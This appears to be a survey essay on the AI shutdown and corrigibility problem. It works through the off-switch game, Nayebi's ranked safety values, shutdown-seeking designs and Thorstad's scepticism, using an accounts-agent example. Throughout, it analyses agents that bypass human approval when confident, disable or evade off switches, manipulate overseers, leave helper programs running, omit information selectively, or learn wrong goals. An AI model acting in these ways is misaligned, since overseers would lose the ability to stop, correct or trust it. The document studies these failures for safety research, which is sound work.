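*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent that is uncertain about human preferences might still not defer. One is that people's signals can mislead. For example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice approves exactly when she wants the hotel, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only slightly more. If her answer is misleading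 with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

An error rate above 1.2% is easy to imagine. Rob might mishear, and Alice might lie, deceive herself or hide her wishes for strategic reasons. For any error rate above zero, an agent that is confident enough will not defer. Designers could try to build an agent that assumes people never send misleading signals, but Neth points out that such an agent would do badly at tasks that require an accurate understanding of people.

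Rob may still listen to Alice. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, whereas hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book no matter what she said. So an agent can value what the human tells it and still refuse to be bound by it. The bookkeeper's agent might ask for her view of every payment and then make them all regardless of her answers.

The agent may also have other ways to learn what she would have told it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that such an agent may prefer to disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide. In the example with fraudulent payments, deferring to a bookkeeper who errs 20% of the time is worth 5.6. If the agent could search the firm's records and reach a verdict that is wrong only 5% of the time, it would get 7.4 by blocking her and trusting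 the records. Better information would then make the agent less deferential as well as more useful.

Neth's other reason is that the agent may not value learning at all. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by I. J. Good that an agent never expects to lose by getting free information before it chooses. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that use ranges of probabilities where the evidence is poor, sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. Designers might want both features for caution. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable, and a sufficiently advanced agent would realise that its updating can fail. Any chance of failure, however small, means there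 is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

One reply is that an agent should ignore unreliable people. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Neth accepts that refusing to defer can be reasonable if the agent's prior, its beliefs before it hears from the human, is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify exactly what people want. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right, which is presumably as hard as specifying what people want.

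The criticism is most damaging when the agent is wrongly confident. Suppose the bookkeeper errs 10% of the time. An agent that is 90% sure a payment is proper defers to her, but one that is 99% sure does not. If the extra confidence is mistaken, the error she needs to correct also takes away her power to stop the payment.

The hotel example may still make deference look more fragile than it is. Rob gains little by asking because a bad booking costs only 5 on average. If the agent in the 99% row thought that a fraudulent payment would cost 500 instead of 20, it would defer to a bookkeeper who erred up to a third of the time. An agent therefore has a much stronger reason to ask when it recognises that the stakes are high, but it may underestimate the harm. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a plan to stop climate change turns the sky permanently orange. An agent confident that people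 will not mind has little reason to ask first.

### When the agent knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI assistant have the same payoff, but each sees only part of the situation. As before, the assistant can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human. Even when the human is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy can require the assistant to bypass her.

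In their example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
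|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. She refuses to run it under version 1.0, where she expects a loss, and approves it under version 2.0, where she expects a gain. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and she approves it only under version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best they can achieve.

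The assistant can always defer without lowering the average payoff if it sees nothing useful that the human doesn't see, which explains the original result, and it never needs to defer if the human sees nothing useful that it doesn't see. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human better information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best strategy has the assistant always wait if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, but run one kind of code without asking if she can see the full number. Seeing the full number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant consults her in fewer cases.

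Letting the assistant communicate more can also make it defer less. If it can tell the human everything it has observed, at least one optimal strategy is to always defer. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change the best strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring. So a bookkeeper who gets a short daily summary from the accounts agent can't assume that a slightly longer one will make the agent more deferential.

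In all of these cases, the people are better off on average when the assistant bypasses them, because it shares their payoff exactly. The game also has only one round, giving feedback doesn't lower the human's payoff, and both sides know the rules. The result is a stronger warning because the assistant can refuse to defer even under these favourable conditions. But if the accounts agent has a slightly wrong idea of what is good for the firm, the same strategy removes the bookkeeper's chance to correct it exactly when the agent is confident enough not to ask.

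### What the human has to do

An obedient agent doesn't protect anyone if the human never asks it to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what has to hold on both sides. Their model separates the human's request, the agent's decision to obey, and whether the agent and any helper programs have actually shut down. An agent might decide to obey and still fail because it has already created helpers that do not stop. They define three conditions:

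1. Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its helpers are certain to shut down.
2. Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect letting the agent continue to turn out worse than stopping it.
3. Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

Obedience also covers shutdown requests that would not arise in practice, so an agent does not satisfy it merely by arranging that nobody ever asks. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that such an agent has a non-negative expected value for the human. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. The result is therefore at least as good on average as shutting down every time,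 which caution guarantees is not harmful.

Caution keeps an agent from making the stop useless while still obeying and leaving the switch alone. Suppose the accounts agent converts the payroll records into a format that only it can read. Stopping it would then be so disruptive that even a vigilant bookkeeper might leave it running.

The bookkeeper can be vigilant in this sense and still miss many frauds, because vigilance depends on what she knows. If she knows only that four in five unusual payments are proper, letting one through is worth 4 on average and blocking it is worth 0. She can then approve them all and remain vigilant, although a fifth are fraudulent. She would also be vigilant if she blocked every payment. Better information would let her stop the agent less often without reducing safety.

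Vigilance has to hold in every situation that can arise, and the human's expectations have to match how the agent actually behaves. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. The agent also has to ensure that she is vigilant, so it may not use threats or deception to avoid a shutdown. It might still manipulate her in other ways, as long as the good it does outweighs the harm. In their example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

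An alternative called shutdown alignment requires the agent to shut down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This removes the need for supervision, but an agent can meet the requirement while manipulating the human and ignoring her instructions, as long as it correctly works out when to stop. The human would then depend entirely on the agent's judgement.

These definitions describe a good outcome but do not yet show how to achieve it. Obedience covers everything from the shutdown request to the last helper program, and vigilance covers the human's decision to make that request. Both are needed to get the benefit.

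### Ranking obedience above the task

In the off-switch game, an agent defers because it expects to gain by deferring. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead proposes rewarding deference directly, with a weight so large that nothing in the task can outweigh it.

The proposal starts from an impossibility result. Nayebi concludes that, across a certain class of environments, no single reward stream can meet all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the utility function. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards, so later rewards count for less. In these environments, shutting down yields zero forever after, the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn, and some states that people consider catastrophic yield a small positive reward. The agent will therefore avoid shutdown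 whenever it expects more than zero from continuing, rewire its reward if it can, and in some environments pass through a catastrophe to reach something valuable.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Almost any agent that maximizes reward would favor an action that always yields more reward than every alternative. The result shows that an ordinary task reward is not enough when such an action is available, but not that every single-number reward fails in every setting.

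Nayebi then gives the agent five separate values, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference: the agent scores 1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses up to a point for changing the probability, as it estimates it, that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it scores 1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
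4. Low impact: it loses up to a point for changing how well a range of other goals could still be met, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. Task: it scores between −B and B for ordinary usefulness.

The agent maximizes the weighted sum

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where U₁ to U₅ are the five scores and α₁ to α₅ are their weights. The weights have to decrease strictly, with gaps large enough that

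α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty that can occur.

If B is 1 and c is ½, weights of 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three conditions. In the worst case, an agent that waits earns 11 for deference but loses 6 for lying, 5 for a high impact and 1 on the task, for a total of −1. In the best case, an agent that acts without approval loses 11 but earns 6 for truthfulness and 1 on the task, for a total of −4. Waiting is therefore better by at least 3 points, whatever the payment is worth.

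These weights have to increase with the reward the task offers. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulation of an agent, the child, and its supervisor, the mother. In the training world, the child does better by switching the mother off once its reward for care falls below about 0.82 times its own reward. In the versions built around stopping, trained agents frequently switched her off when their own reward was set high.

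Nayebi's one-round theorem shows that, with suitable weights, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells only the truth, takes the lowest-impact option, and pursues the task only as far as these priorities allow. This holds no matter how often the human errs or who has better information. If the bookkeeper errs 40% of the time, deferring on the unusual payment is worth 3.2 and acting is worth 4. The agent in the off-switch game would therefore bypass her, but an agent with Nayebi's weights would still ask for her approval.

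The agent achieves that reliability by asking the bookkeeper to approve every action, including the most routine payment, so the firm saves much less work and she may start to approve requests without reading them. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes the weighted score perfectly, that waiting is always possible and that her refusal actually stops the action. It therefore secures the non-interference link, but the signal and mechanism links remain assumptions because the program around the agent still has to deliver her answer and enforce it.

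An agent that keeps the switch accessible will also not necessarily maintain it. The penalty applies to any change in the chance that the switch works, so the agent is penalized as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. Truthfulness does not require it to report the fault either, because it can stay silent without lying. The agent can therefore fail Soares and colleagues' third condition, which requires it to repair the switch or at least give a warning.

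The truthfulness score also allows selective honesty. When several true messages are otherwise equal, the agent chooses the one that leads to the best task score, given how the human will respond. If the task score is slightly wrong, the agent might truthfully tell the bookkeeper that an invoice is due today but not mention that it has already paid a similar one. Nayebi recognises that a true message can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact score to limit the damage, but one duplicate payment may have too little impact for that score to help.

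A corrigible agent can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so the agent asks for approval each time and the outcome is still −2. To show that the five values benefit people, Nayebi has to assume Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. Whether the agent is stopped when it should be therefore still depends on the human overseeing it.

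### Several rounds and imperfect training

In practice, developers would have to train the values into the agent, and training is imprecise. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. If the learned total score is never wrong by more than ε_model, and the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl, then

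Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The Δs are safety margins that the weights determine. In the example they are 3, 5 and ½, so the last factor is about 2.5. Even with perfect planning, to guarantee a failure rate below 1%, the learned score would have to be accurate to about 0.001 on a scale from −31 to 18, or roughly one part in 50,000. Other weights can relax this to about one part in 12,000 for the same B and c. A less accurate agent might still behave well, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

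The abstract describes the error as mean-squared, which is an average, but the proof requires the error to be small in every possible situation. A score with a low average error could be nearly perfect on ten thousand ordinary payments and still be badly wrong on an emergency stop that never came up in training.

The multi-step theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and can create helpers. Let T be the number of rounds and γ the discount factor, so that a reward one round later counts only γ times as much. The probability of at least one failure is then at most

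(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where C is the sum of three terms 1/(Δ − ε₀), one for each margin, and ε₀ allows for the effect of today's choice on later rewards. With no errors at all, the bound is zero and the agent stays corrigible in every round.

The bound requires every margin to exceed ε₀ = 2γM/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score possible in one round, with every component at full size. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for discount factors below a limit, which is at most one third and falls as the smallest impact penalty shrinks. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, known as reward clipping. But the weights must meet all the conditions at once. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, while the ordering and the first gap make M greater than 4.5α₄, so the requirement can hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below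 1, which means a discount factor under 0.1. An agent with such a low discount factor gives a reward two rounds away less than 1% of its full weight, so it could hardly plan a month's payments. The proof does not show how clipping would extend the guarantee to agents that plan further ahead.

The allowance for error also shrinks quickly with more rounds. With a discount factor of 0.1, each additional round adds a term to the bound ten times larger than the last, and over five rounds the terms sum to 11,111. To give the same guarantee as in a single round, the learned values would have to be thousands of times more accurate.

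The multi-step model represents a gradual loss of oversight with a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (no human control). As long as the agent has not failed, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For ten rounds, the upper bound on the chance of losing more than nine-tenths of control is 96%, which is too high to offer much reassurance. The theorem also guarantees a net benefit only if every safe round is worth as much as the best possible round, a condition that few real tasks would meet.

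The theorem assumes that every helper program inherits the same five values. This secures the effect link for helpers that also receive the stop, but it doesn't cover payments already sent or programs started by another route. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent altered by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility.

In the workshop version, Nayebi describes the framework as "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". This fairly describes the one-round result if corrigibility means the requirements on the utility function and not the wider duty to repair safety measures. In the longer paper, Nayebi suggests ways to measure each value in current language models, such as scoring deference by the probability that the model produces a stop marker, but reports no experiments with them. Nayebi also acknowledges that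 the measures of honesty and impact suit chat-length interactions and would need richer training data for agents that work for hours.

A strict ranking can make a training error worse, because the agent pursues its highest value at the expense of everything below it. Suppose the accounts agent has learned to count last month's approval as approval for a new payment. It scores itself 1 for deference when it should score −1. The weights above turn this into a 22-point error, while the task score can vary by only 2 points, and the agent registers no uncertainty about whether it is deferring. A kernel that requires a fresh signature from the bookkeeper for each payment would catch this mistake, whatever the agent has learned, but it could not make the agent tell her what she needs to know before she signs.

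## Designing agents that want to be shut down

Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that neither prevents nor causes the press of its shutdown button. Some researchers deliberately drop the requirement that the agent not cause the press. They would make shutdown the agent's main goal and put the switch out of its reach, so that it works for people while it waits or in exchange for being switched off. If it became capable enough to get past its restraints, it would use that ability to switch itself off.

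When an agent is designed to want shutdown, its access to the stop mechanism is the safety feature, and the agent is dangerous if it cannot reach the mechanism. A structural lock, by contrast, keeps the agent away from the mechanism, and an agent that is indifferent to shutdown leaves it alone.

### How a change of sign reverses the motive

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an early formal version of this idea. It studies an idealized agent that knows the probability of each consequence of its actions and maximizes its expected future reward. After shutdown, which the paper calls death, the agent receives no more observations or rewards, so shutdown is worth zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to shut it down, provided it can still earn some reward. If every reward is negative, it takes such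 an action as soon as one is available.

Suppose the accounts agent has three steps of work left, with rewards of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. Carrying on is worth 2.1, so the agent prefers it to shutdown, which is worth zero. If each reward were 1 lower, carrying on would be worth −0.9, and the agent would prefer shutdown. Shifting all rewards by the same amount normally doesn't change such an agent's choices, but it does here because the value of shutdown stays at zero.

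Martin and colleagues suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts a system down when it becomes dangerous. Designers usually have to define the danger in advance, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way around the definition. With negative rewards, they would not need a definition, because the agent would end itself once it was competent enough to do so. Martin and colleagues called the proposal tentative because an agent that seeks its own end is itself a safety risk, and giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge.

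Another of their results concerns agents that have to learn how the world works. Such an agent only observes histories in which it survived, so it grows more confident that its actions carry no risk of ending it, even when they do. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a certain action shuts it down one time in ten, and a 50% probability that the action never does. After surviving twenty attempts, it would lower the first probability to about 11%. A shutdown-seeking agent might therefore abandon a shutdown method that works only occasionally and look for a more drastic one, so designers would want a method that works every time.

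### Work in exchange for shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) develops the idea into a proposal for useful systems. The agent's only final goal is to be shut down, but an "unfriendly environment" prevents this, ideally until the agent develops a dangerous capability. Operators worried about hacking could put the shutdown button behind a lock that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent without that skill must complete tasks to be shut down. The accounts agent might pay a month's invoices correctly, after which the bookkeeper switches it off and starts a new one.

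Shutdown is much easier to define as a goal than human flourishing, for instance as computing use below a certain threshold, and the same definition works for any job. It is also harder to pursue to excess. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips may go on making spares and recounting them, because it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. An agent whose goal is to shut down is less prone to this, because it can be sure it hasn't succeeded while it is still running and can't do anything further once it has shut down.

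The bookkeeper would gain an agent with no reason to resist her stop command, but she would still have to send it. The agent could reach its own shutdown button only with a dangerous capability, and paying a supplier four times requires none, so the payments would continue until she noticed them.

The forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, named after a cartoon character that exists only to finish a task and vanish, makes a similar proposal. One commenter objected that withholding shutdown until the work is done amounts to a threat. A sophisticated agent might refuse to work, reasoning that people would not build agents like it if such agents never gave in to threats. The commenter thought the idea could at most serve as a warning, with developers training increasingly capable systems to want shutdown and going no further once one achieved it. The author agreed that this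 version needs fewer assumptions, but replied that an agent could also value the task for its own sake, though less than shutdown. The post also acknowledges the moral worry that such an agent, if it has experiences, might suffer from wanting not to exist.

### A safety valve

In Conitzer's design, the agent works behind a deliberately modest inner barrier. Just beyond that barrier is a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button, and around both is an outer barrier, as strong as the designers can make it. Conitzer compares the design to a safety valve that opens when the pressure reaches a set level. The agent can do useful work for people through a restricted interface, such as text messages. Conitzer allows for either a bargain or a secondary goal, which the agent pursues if it can't shut itself down.

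The inner barrier should contain an agent of ordinary ability but let it through as soon as its abilities become worrying. Suppose the accounts agent learned to manipulate the bookkeeper through its messages before it could get past the inner barrier. It could then use her to bring about its shutdown, or to do other things in the world, before it had any chance to stop itself. Conitzer would say that the inner barrier was too strong. Every worrying capability must therefore give the agent a way to reach the shutdown button that is easier than doing harm. An agent that can manipulate people might reach it by solving puzzles about what other people think, which is easier than manipulating a real person. For an agent with unrestricted web access, a single visit to a public page might be enough to shut it down.

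Other tripwires use a monitor to look for dangerous thoughts or actions, which an agent may try to hide. A shutdown-seeking agent has no reason to hide from the valve, because triggering it achieves the agent's main goal. This is the strongest argument for the design, but it holds only if the designers have thought of every dangerous capability. Conitzer accepts that they may misjudge some.

### Harmful routes and large preparations

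If a bookkeeper switches off an agent whenever it misbehaves, and the agent wants to be shut down, its quickest route may be to pay the same supplier four times. Soares and colleagues objected that such agents would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the design fails safely, because the agent ends up switched off and its operators can adjust the next version. For example, if an agent that should draw cute animals draws disturbing ones instead, the operators can make misbehaviour a poor way to reach shutdown. One method is a slow shutdown, which reduces the agent's computing power until it is almost off and too weak to manipulate anyone or speed up the process. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that the objection would be decisive only if nobody could design an adequate environment.

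That last point seems to put the burden of proof in the wrong place, since people who rely on a safety device ought to show that it works. The first reply also fits pictures better than payments, because people can delete a disturbing picture but the firm may never recover its money. A kernel could refuse payments while the agent winds down, but then the firm would be relying on the lock again.

An agent that wants to be shut down could do great harm in the process. Conitzer mentions an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world. Rewarding only the press of a shutdown button would rule that out, but the agent might find a way to press the button and keep running. Conitzer suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button, quickly and gracefully. Designers would then have to specify "gracefully", and research on agents that change their surroundings as little as possible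 might help.

Even an agent that intends to use the shutdown button might prepare extensively first. It might gather resources to make sure the shutdown works, arrange backup plans, or create other AI systems to confirm the result. Goldstein and Robinson think this is unlikely because an agent that tried to overpower people first would risk being blocked, so trying to shut down right away is more reliable. People who noticed the preparations could also let it shut down.

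This is a good reply if the agent cares only about ending its current run. If it wants to stay off permanently, pressing the button leaves an obstacle, because people might restart it. If it wants a temporary shutdown, Goldstein and Robinson note that it may first set up defences to protect itself while it is off. They also warn that an agent that regards its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them all. Conitzer adds that an agent might help similar agents shut down in the hope that they would do the same for it. Designers would therefore have to be precise about what counts as the agent and how long it should stay off.

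Helper programs pose the same problem here as in the other designs. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking agent to give its helpers the same goal, because it would face the same risk people do, that a new system might learn the wrong one. That makes sense for a helper that could interfere with the agent's shutdown. But a helper that keeps paying suppliers after the agent shuts down does not affect whether the agent achieves its goal, so the agent has little reason to make sure the helper can be stopped.

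### Goals that training fails to instill

A simple way to train the agent is to reward it each time it presses a shutdown button. It might then learn to value the press itself and disable the button's effect so that it could keep pressing, or it might learn to maximize the number of times it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards, as in the work of Martin and colleagues, may avoid the first mistake. They concede that the agent could still learn some other goal, behave well in tests in order to be released, or change its goal later. It might also resist if people tried to remove its shutdown goal, so they do not claim that it is corrigible.

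They claim that the goal is easier to train than utility indifference, which requires an exact balance between running and shutting down. This is plausible for an agent whose only goal is shutdown, but an agent with a secondary task also needs a balance, though a less exact one. Conitzer worries that such an agent might spend all its time looking for the button, but thinks designers can get it to give up the search soon and start on its task.

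Suppose the accounts agent has a year of work ahead, or 8,760 hours, and scores 1 point for each hour worked. Shutting itself down scores 10,000 points at the start of the year and 1.1 points less for every hour that passes. If it can reach the button, it should press at once, because another hour of work earns 1 point and costs 1.1. If it can't, an hour spent trying gives up 1 point for a small chance of gaining about 1,240, the difference between 10,000 and a full year's work. Trying is worthwhile only while the chance of success in that hour is above

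1 / 1,240 ≈ 0.08%,

so an agent that makes no progress soon turns to the invoices.

If training went slightly wrong and an hour's work was worth 1.2 points to the agent, it would score more by working all year and pressing the button at the end, even if it could have escaped on the first day. Doubling both the shutdown score and the rate at which it falls would correct this, but the agent would then keep trying to escape until its hourly chance of success fell below about 0.009%. Designers therefore have to accept more wasted effort if they want more tolerance for errors in training.

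A prompt is only one of the things that shape what a language model does. Conitzer points out that a model earlier trained or instructed to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown to finish the secondary task, even if the prompt told it to shut down quickly. None of the three papers reports an experiment showing how likely this is.

### After the agent has shut itself down

Suppose the accounts agent reaches its button. The firm can investigate, or it can strengthen the inner barrier and restart the agent in time for payday. Conitzer warns that if operators restart immediately with a stronger barrier, the original safeguard was pointless. Competition could make such restarts routine, with each company accepting a little more risk than the last. Even operators who investigate each shutdown might address only the capability that caused it, and eventually encounter a dangerous one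 that nobody anticipated.

Goldstein and Robinson see repeated attempts as a benefit, since each early shutdown teaches people how to build a better environment. Repeated attempts can help or do harm, depending on why the agent shut down early. A harder puzzle is a sensible repair if the agent solved one unrelated to any danger. But if the agent had become dangerously capable, a harder puzzle only lets the next version become more dangerous before it stops. The operators have to tell these cases apart while they are losing money, and the design doesn't help them do it. Conitzer notes that any approach that shuts an AI down after a warning faces a similar temptation to try again.

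The agent may also fail to reach its button for years, while people come to depend on it, and then find a way. Conitzer suggests exits that an agent finds either immediately or never, so that any shutdown comes before anyone relies on the system. Where that isn't possible, people might fall back on an older, less capable AI. This would not help if a change in the world, such as a widely publicized discovery, gave the agent its way out, because the older systems might be able to use it too. Firms with similar agents could all lose them in the same week. If an expired software license stops payroll, someone can renew it, but an agent that has learned how to reach its button will presumably do so again after every restart.

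### What a proof would have to assume

Conitzer sketches a theorem under which nobody would ever create a dangerous AI. It describes each AI by a capabilities vector, a list of scores for its various abilities. For every dangerous vector c, there must be a vector a, lower in every score, such that:

1. an AI with capabilities a, or anything above a, can get past the inner barrier;
2. before anyone tries an AI as capable as c, people will try one with capabilities b, between a and c, and finish evaluating it;
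3. that AI will immediately get past the inner barrier and press the button;
4. people will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The proof is by contradiction. If someone had created an AI with capabilities c, people would have tried one with capabilities b first. That AI would have shut itself down, and people would not have gone on to build a more capable one, so the AI with capabilities c could not exist.

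The vectors show why each danger needs its own exit. Suppose the two scores measure hacking and persuasion, and an AI at (8, 6) is dangerous. An exit that opens at (5, 4) covers this AI, provided developers test one at around (6, 5) on the way. The exit does not cover an AI at (2, 9), which is dangerously persuasive but hacks too poorly to reach the required score of 5. That AI needs another exit, perhaps at (1, 6). The second assumption fails if one training run takes developers from (4, 3) straight to (8, 6).

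Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and offers the theorem mainly to show how hard a foolproof design would be. The fourth is probably the least realistic, since it requires every developer to stop at the first warning. Conitzer doesn't expect a general proof even of the weaker claim that adding the valve to other safeguards would do no harm, because an AI that escaped by accident might turn out to be good for people, and stopping it would then be harmful. Such a proof would require assuming that people want every AI with worrying capabilities shut down.

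The valve could also do harm in a more ordinary way. Unlike an agent that only wants to pay invoices, an accounts agent that wants shutdown but can't reach the button has a reason to make the bookkeeper angry enough to switch it off. If it can already cause enough trouble to do that, it could do a lot of damage without getting past the inner barrier.

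## Do AI agents resist shutdown? The sceptical case and the test results

The neutral, deferential and shutdown-seeking designs all have drawbacks, which are worth accepting only if ordinary agents would otherwise resist being stopped. In June 2026, Thorstad argued that nobody has shown they would in the cases that matter most. People who doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) often say that someone would simply switch the system off. The usual reply is that this may be hard. Thorstad makes that reply precise as the claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that stops when asked, and does not prevent people from asking, in circumstances where its actions would lead to such a catastrophe.

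On this definition, an agent that ignores a stop command halfway through a maths quiz is only weak evidence. Thorstad argues that existing arguments that a dangerous agent would be hard to stop rest on assumptions nobody has properly defended, but does not claim that stopping one would be easy.

### One goal or many

Russell's coffee machine illustrates a general argument. Staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with almost any goal will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that the first half of this argument considers only one goal at a time, while a real agent may have several. The accounts agent might aim both to pay invoices and to respect the bookkeeper's wishes. Once she has asked it to stop, staying on would help it pay invoices but go against her wishes. Whether it resists depends on how much weight each aim has, which the general argument doesn't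 cover.

The gap widens when a catastrophe is at stake, because a catastrophe would defeat most goals. An agent that wants to pay suppliers, for example, needs suppliers to exist. The argument would have to assume that the agent places no value on human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh a catastrophe, to reach its conclusion. Thorstad rightly calls these strong premises.

However, an agent can also resist shutdown because it does not realise that it is causing a catastrophe. Thorstad defines the dangerous circumstances by what the agent's actions would actually lead to, not by what the agent expects. An agent with decent goals but inaccurate predictions, like the one in Russell's example that turns the sky orange, could therefore resist in these circumstances. It would have to be wrong about the danger and also unpersuaded when someone told it to stop, so the dispute depends on how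 a request to stop affects an agent.

### The dog and the request

According to Thorstad, Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody in it asks the agent to do anything. Thorstad's dog, for example, picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating the thing, but a conditional preference for dropping it, given that his owner has told him to.

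Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request can change the agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on is dangerous, as in the off-switch game. It also makes tampering an act of disobedience, which an agent that cares about people's wishes will be averse to, apart from its consequences. Such an agent violates the theorem's sixth assumption, which rules out an aversion to the tampering itself.

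Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the accounts agent if all goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster, and stopping is worth 0. The agent estimates the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, so carrying on is worth about 9. It also estimates that the bookkeeper is fifty times as likely to order a stop when a disaster is coming as when one is not. If she orders a stop, the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster rises to nearly 5%, the value of carrying on falls to about −38, and the agent prefers to stop.

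The example supports Thorstad, but the result depends on the agent's initial estimate of the risk. If it had put the chance of disaster at one in 100,000, the same request would raise it only to about one in 2,000. Carrying on would still be worth about 9.5, and the agent would ignore the bookkeeper unless it also objected to disobedience itself. Thorstad says that defenders of the claim would have to assume agents that are badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after people have stated those preferences emphatically. But the agent in this example cares a great deal about avoiding disaster and understands what the bookkeeper wants. It would ignore her because it is overconfident, which is a much more ordinary fault.

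The dog example also leaves out part of the problem, because it covers only what happens after a request. Thorstad's own definition requires that the agent not prevent people from asking, and an agent could prevent that only before they ask. A dog that drops things on command may still learn to carry them behind the sofa before anyone gives the command. An agent that cares about people's wishes might also refrain from such evasion, but a preference that takes effect only when the request arrives would not prevent it.

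Thorstad accepts that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but thinks such agents are a long way from ones that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning not to: "My dog does not always do what I want ..." Most owners, though, know their dogs better than developers know their models. Thornley gives a practical reason for not relying on good values. Developers may fail to instil them and, unless they come to understand the inner workings of models much better, will find it hard to tell whether they have succeeded.

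### How much training settles

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) proved a theorem meant to show that even well-trained agents will resist shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They start from the premise that many different goals can fit the same training. In one case they cite, researchers trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had fitted the training equally well.

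In the theorem, an agent reaches a situation unlike anything in its training and can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects once. Carrying on leads to other states, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. Suppose the agent gives each step's reward half the weight of the one before, so that a state it revisits at every step is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times its reward. If the reward is 5 for the shutdown state and 2 for a state it can revisit, shutting down is worth 5 and carrying on is worth 2 × 2 = 4, so the agent shuts down.

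Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 2 and carrying on worth 5 × 2 = 10, so the agent carries on. Because neither state came up in training, the swapped goal fits the training as well as the original. Every goal that favours shutdown has such a counterpart for each state that the agent can revisit often enough. With n of these states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least half with one such state, and at least nine in ten with nine.

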